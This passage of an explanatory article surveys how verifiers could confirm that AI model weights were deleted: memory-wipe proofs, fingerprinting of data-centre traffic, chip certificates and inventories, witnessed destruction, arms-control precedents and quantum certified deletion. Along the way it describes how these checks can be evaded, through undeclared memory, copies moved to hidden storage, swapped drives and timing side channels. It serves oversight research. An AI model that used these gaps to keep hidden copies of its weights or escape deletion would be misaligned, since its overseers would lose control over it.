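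In *Memory Wipes*, the blogger samdorey applies the same method to whole AI clusters, without requiring the verifier to trust the owner's hardware. The wipe is meant to take minutes, though a small amount of memory may be impossible to wipe. But an initial test by the engineering company Amodo Design reportedly took about 24 hours for one rack and left more than 100 TB unwiped, enough for 100 copies of a 1 TB model. Moving flash drives out of the racks would probably help, but somebody would then have to wipe or destroy them separately.

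### What a successful proof leaves out

Perito and Tsudik were worried about malware, which can't add memory to a sensor. A state or company that wants to keep a model owns the hardware and can modify it. If an accelerator has 300 GB of memory and its owner declares 288 GB, it can pass the test with 12 GB of old data intact. The protocol proves that the device has stored at least n random bits, but not that it has no additional capacity. Perito and Tsudik say that purely software-based checks are impossible against modified hardware. Verifiers would therefore have to open a sample of devices and compare the chips inside with the manufacturer's design. Flash drives are harder to check because they contain spare blocks even when unmodified.

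Passing the test also doesn't rule out that a laboratory could find traces of the old data. Bursuc and colleagues stress that such a protocol is not a forensic erasure tool. This matters a great deal for storage but little for working memory, which a power cut would clear anyway.

The proof doesn't cover devices that the owner never declared or copies moved elsewhere before the test. A developer could send the weights to hidden storage and then wipe every accelerator. To rule this out, verifiers would need records from before the model existed.

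*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a way to create such records. Taps on every data cable into or out of a data centre would calculate hashes of all the traffic. An auditor could later pick any stretch of traffic and require the owner to send the original data to a secure checking facility. If the owner substituted something harmless, its hash would not match. A separate gateway would remove signals that hashes can't detect, such as messages hidden in the timing of data packets. Even if those signals could still carry 1 kilobit per second, leaking a 1 TB model would take about 250 years.

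Nobody can yet rely on this method in a real data centre. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. A tap would also miss a drive that somebody carried out of the building, as would a cap on outgoing data.

The accelerators could also keep their own records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes certificates that would attest which code and data produced a given model. If the chips could run only approved startup software, the owner might be unable to delete a certificate or avoid creating one. Verifiers could use the certificates to list the declared machines that had ever handled a model, but the list would not include machines in a secret cluster. If engineers could make reliable, tamper-proof chips that blocked forbidden work, those chips could make such a cluster useless.

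### Serial numbers, furnaces and debris

Proposals for AI agreements usually combine electronic checks with physical ones. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, for example, lists physical monitoring and disconnection from outside networks alongside memory wiping.

An inventory of chips is the easiest physical check to design. Inspectors could compare the serial numbers in a data centre with the manufacturer's sales records. If 1% of a state's 100,000 declared accelerators were missing or fake, checking 500 at random would have a 99% chance of revealing at least one. Few companies make advanced chips, and the United Nations' *verification of frontier ai* (2025) notes that few have large amounts of computing power and that measuring it is technically viable. Barnett thinks new chips would be considerably easier to track than those already sold. Smuggled chips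 leave no formal records, and states may refuse to let rivals into military data centres. He suggests that satellite images, power use and supply records could partly compensate for these gaps.

A complete inventory of accelerators would help governments deny hardware to a rogue AI, but it would be almost no help in finding stored copies of its weights, because manufacturers sell hundreds of millions of drives a year and nobody tracks where they end up.

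Witnessed destruction gives much stronger evidence, but only about the object destroyed. Inspectors can check a drive's serial number, seal it in a container, follow it to the furnace and stay until it melts. They then know that this drive will never be read again, but not whether someone copied it beforehand, or moved its memory chips into another case and fitted blank ones. Seals and cameras help detect such copying or swapping, but only from the day they are installed.

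Inspectors who arrive after the destruction can weigh the debris to estimate how many drives it came from, and test samples to see whether the magnetic film got hot enough to lose its pattern. But the more thoroughly the drives were destroyed, the less inspectors can learn about what they contained. A properly melted drive that held the weights looks the same as one that was always empty, so a state could hand over debris from a thousand blank drives and keep the drive that held the weights.

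Inspectors need to know what is on a drive before it goes into the furnace. They could compare a hash of its contents with one that the developer had registered during training. That would show that the drive held the right file without the inspectors copying it. However, the machine that calculates the hash has to read all the weights, so both sides would have to trust that it kept nothing.

### What arms inspectors have learned

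Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent for intrusive inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other monitor nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Under START I, the United States cut up B-52 bombers and left the pieces in the open for about three months so that Russian satellites could photograph them. This method worked because a bomber is large, takes years to build and can't be copied.

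A developer that destroys its own drives in a panic might not be believed when it says that nothing was kept, so it should invite witnesses first if there is time. Iraq secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons in 1991, with no inspectors present and few reliable records. Inspectors spent years trying to account for them, and the American and British governments cited the gaps when they argued for war in 2003. Searchers found no stockpiles after the invasion.

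South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs before it let inspectors in. The International Atomic Energy Agency then compared years of operating records from the enrichment plant with the uranium that remained, and found no sign that any was missing. Inspectors could similarly compare a chip factory's production records with the chips they can account for. This method wouldn't work for model weights, because copying a file uses up no material, so a hidden copy would leave no shortfall.

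Verifying that declared items were destroyed does not prove that nothing else was kept. In 2013 Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons material, and international inspectors verified that the material was destroyed. In 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, and a United Nations inquiry held the Syrian government responsible.

A state may also refuse to declare everything at once, for fear of giving its enemies a list of targets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a proposal to solve this problem in nuclear treaties with a "cryptographic escrow". The state hands over an encrypted inventory on the first day and unlocks parts of it as trust grows. Rivals can't read the locked parts, and the state can't change them. The method would also suit a list of data centres or checkpoints. It makes later lies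 harder, but it wouldn't reveal anything the state left off the list at the start.

### Deletion that quantum physics can certify

One kind of deletion does come with a proof that the holder kept no usable copy. In 2020 the cryptographers Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam described an encryption scheme that relies on qubits. A photon can carry a bit as an upright or a diagonal polarisation, and measuring it the wrong way gives a random result and destroys the original bit. The scheme works roughly like this:

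1. The sender prepares a row of photons. Some carry random bits in upright form, which the sender uses to mask the message. The others, at secret positions, carry diagonal check bits.
2. The sender gives the photons and the masked message to the holder but keeps the key, which includes the list of positions.
3. To certify deletion, the holder measures every photon diagonally and reports the results.
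4. The sender compares the results with the check bits.

A holder who instead measured every photon upright, to save the masking bits, would get each check bit right only half the time. The chance of passing 100 checks would be about one in 10^30. A holder who measured diagonally would pass, but would destroy the masking bits and be unable to read the message even if the key leaked later. The holder can't copy the photons first, because quantum mechanics rules out copying an unknown quantum state.

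Ordinary data has no such protection. Weights on a disk or in an accelerator are known bits that can be read without changing them, so anyone with access can copy them without leaving a trace. Encoding the weights in photons afterwards wouldn't affect copies that already existed. The certificate covers only an encrypted file that the holder received in quantum form and never decrypted.

The scheme could in principle work for a custodian who stores a backup for the developer. Encoding a 1 TB model directly would take trillions of qubits, far more than anyone can store, but the developer could encrypt the weights in the ordinary way and encode only the 256-bit key in qubits. The custodian could then prove that it had given up the key without ever learning it. The developer could not prove the same, because it had the weights before encrypting them. Anyone who had run the model could not prove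 it either, because accelerators need the weights in ordinary memory.
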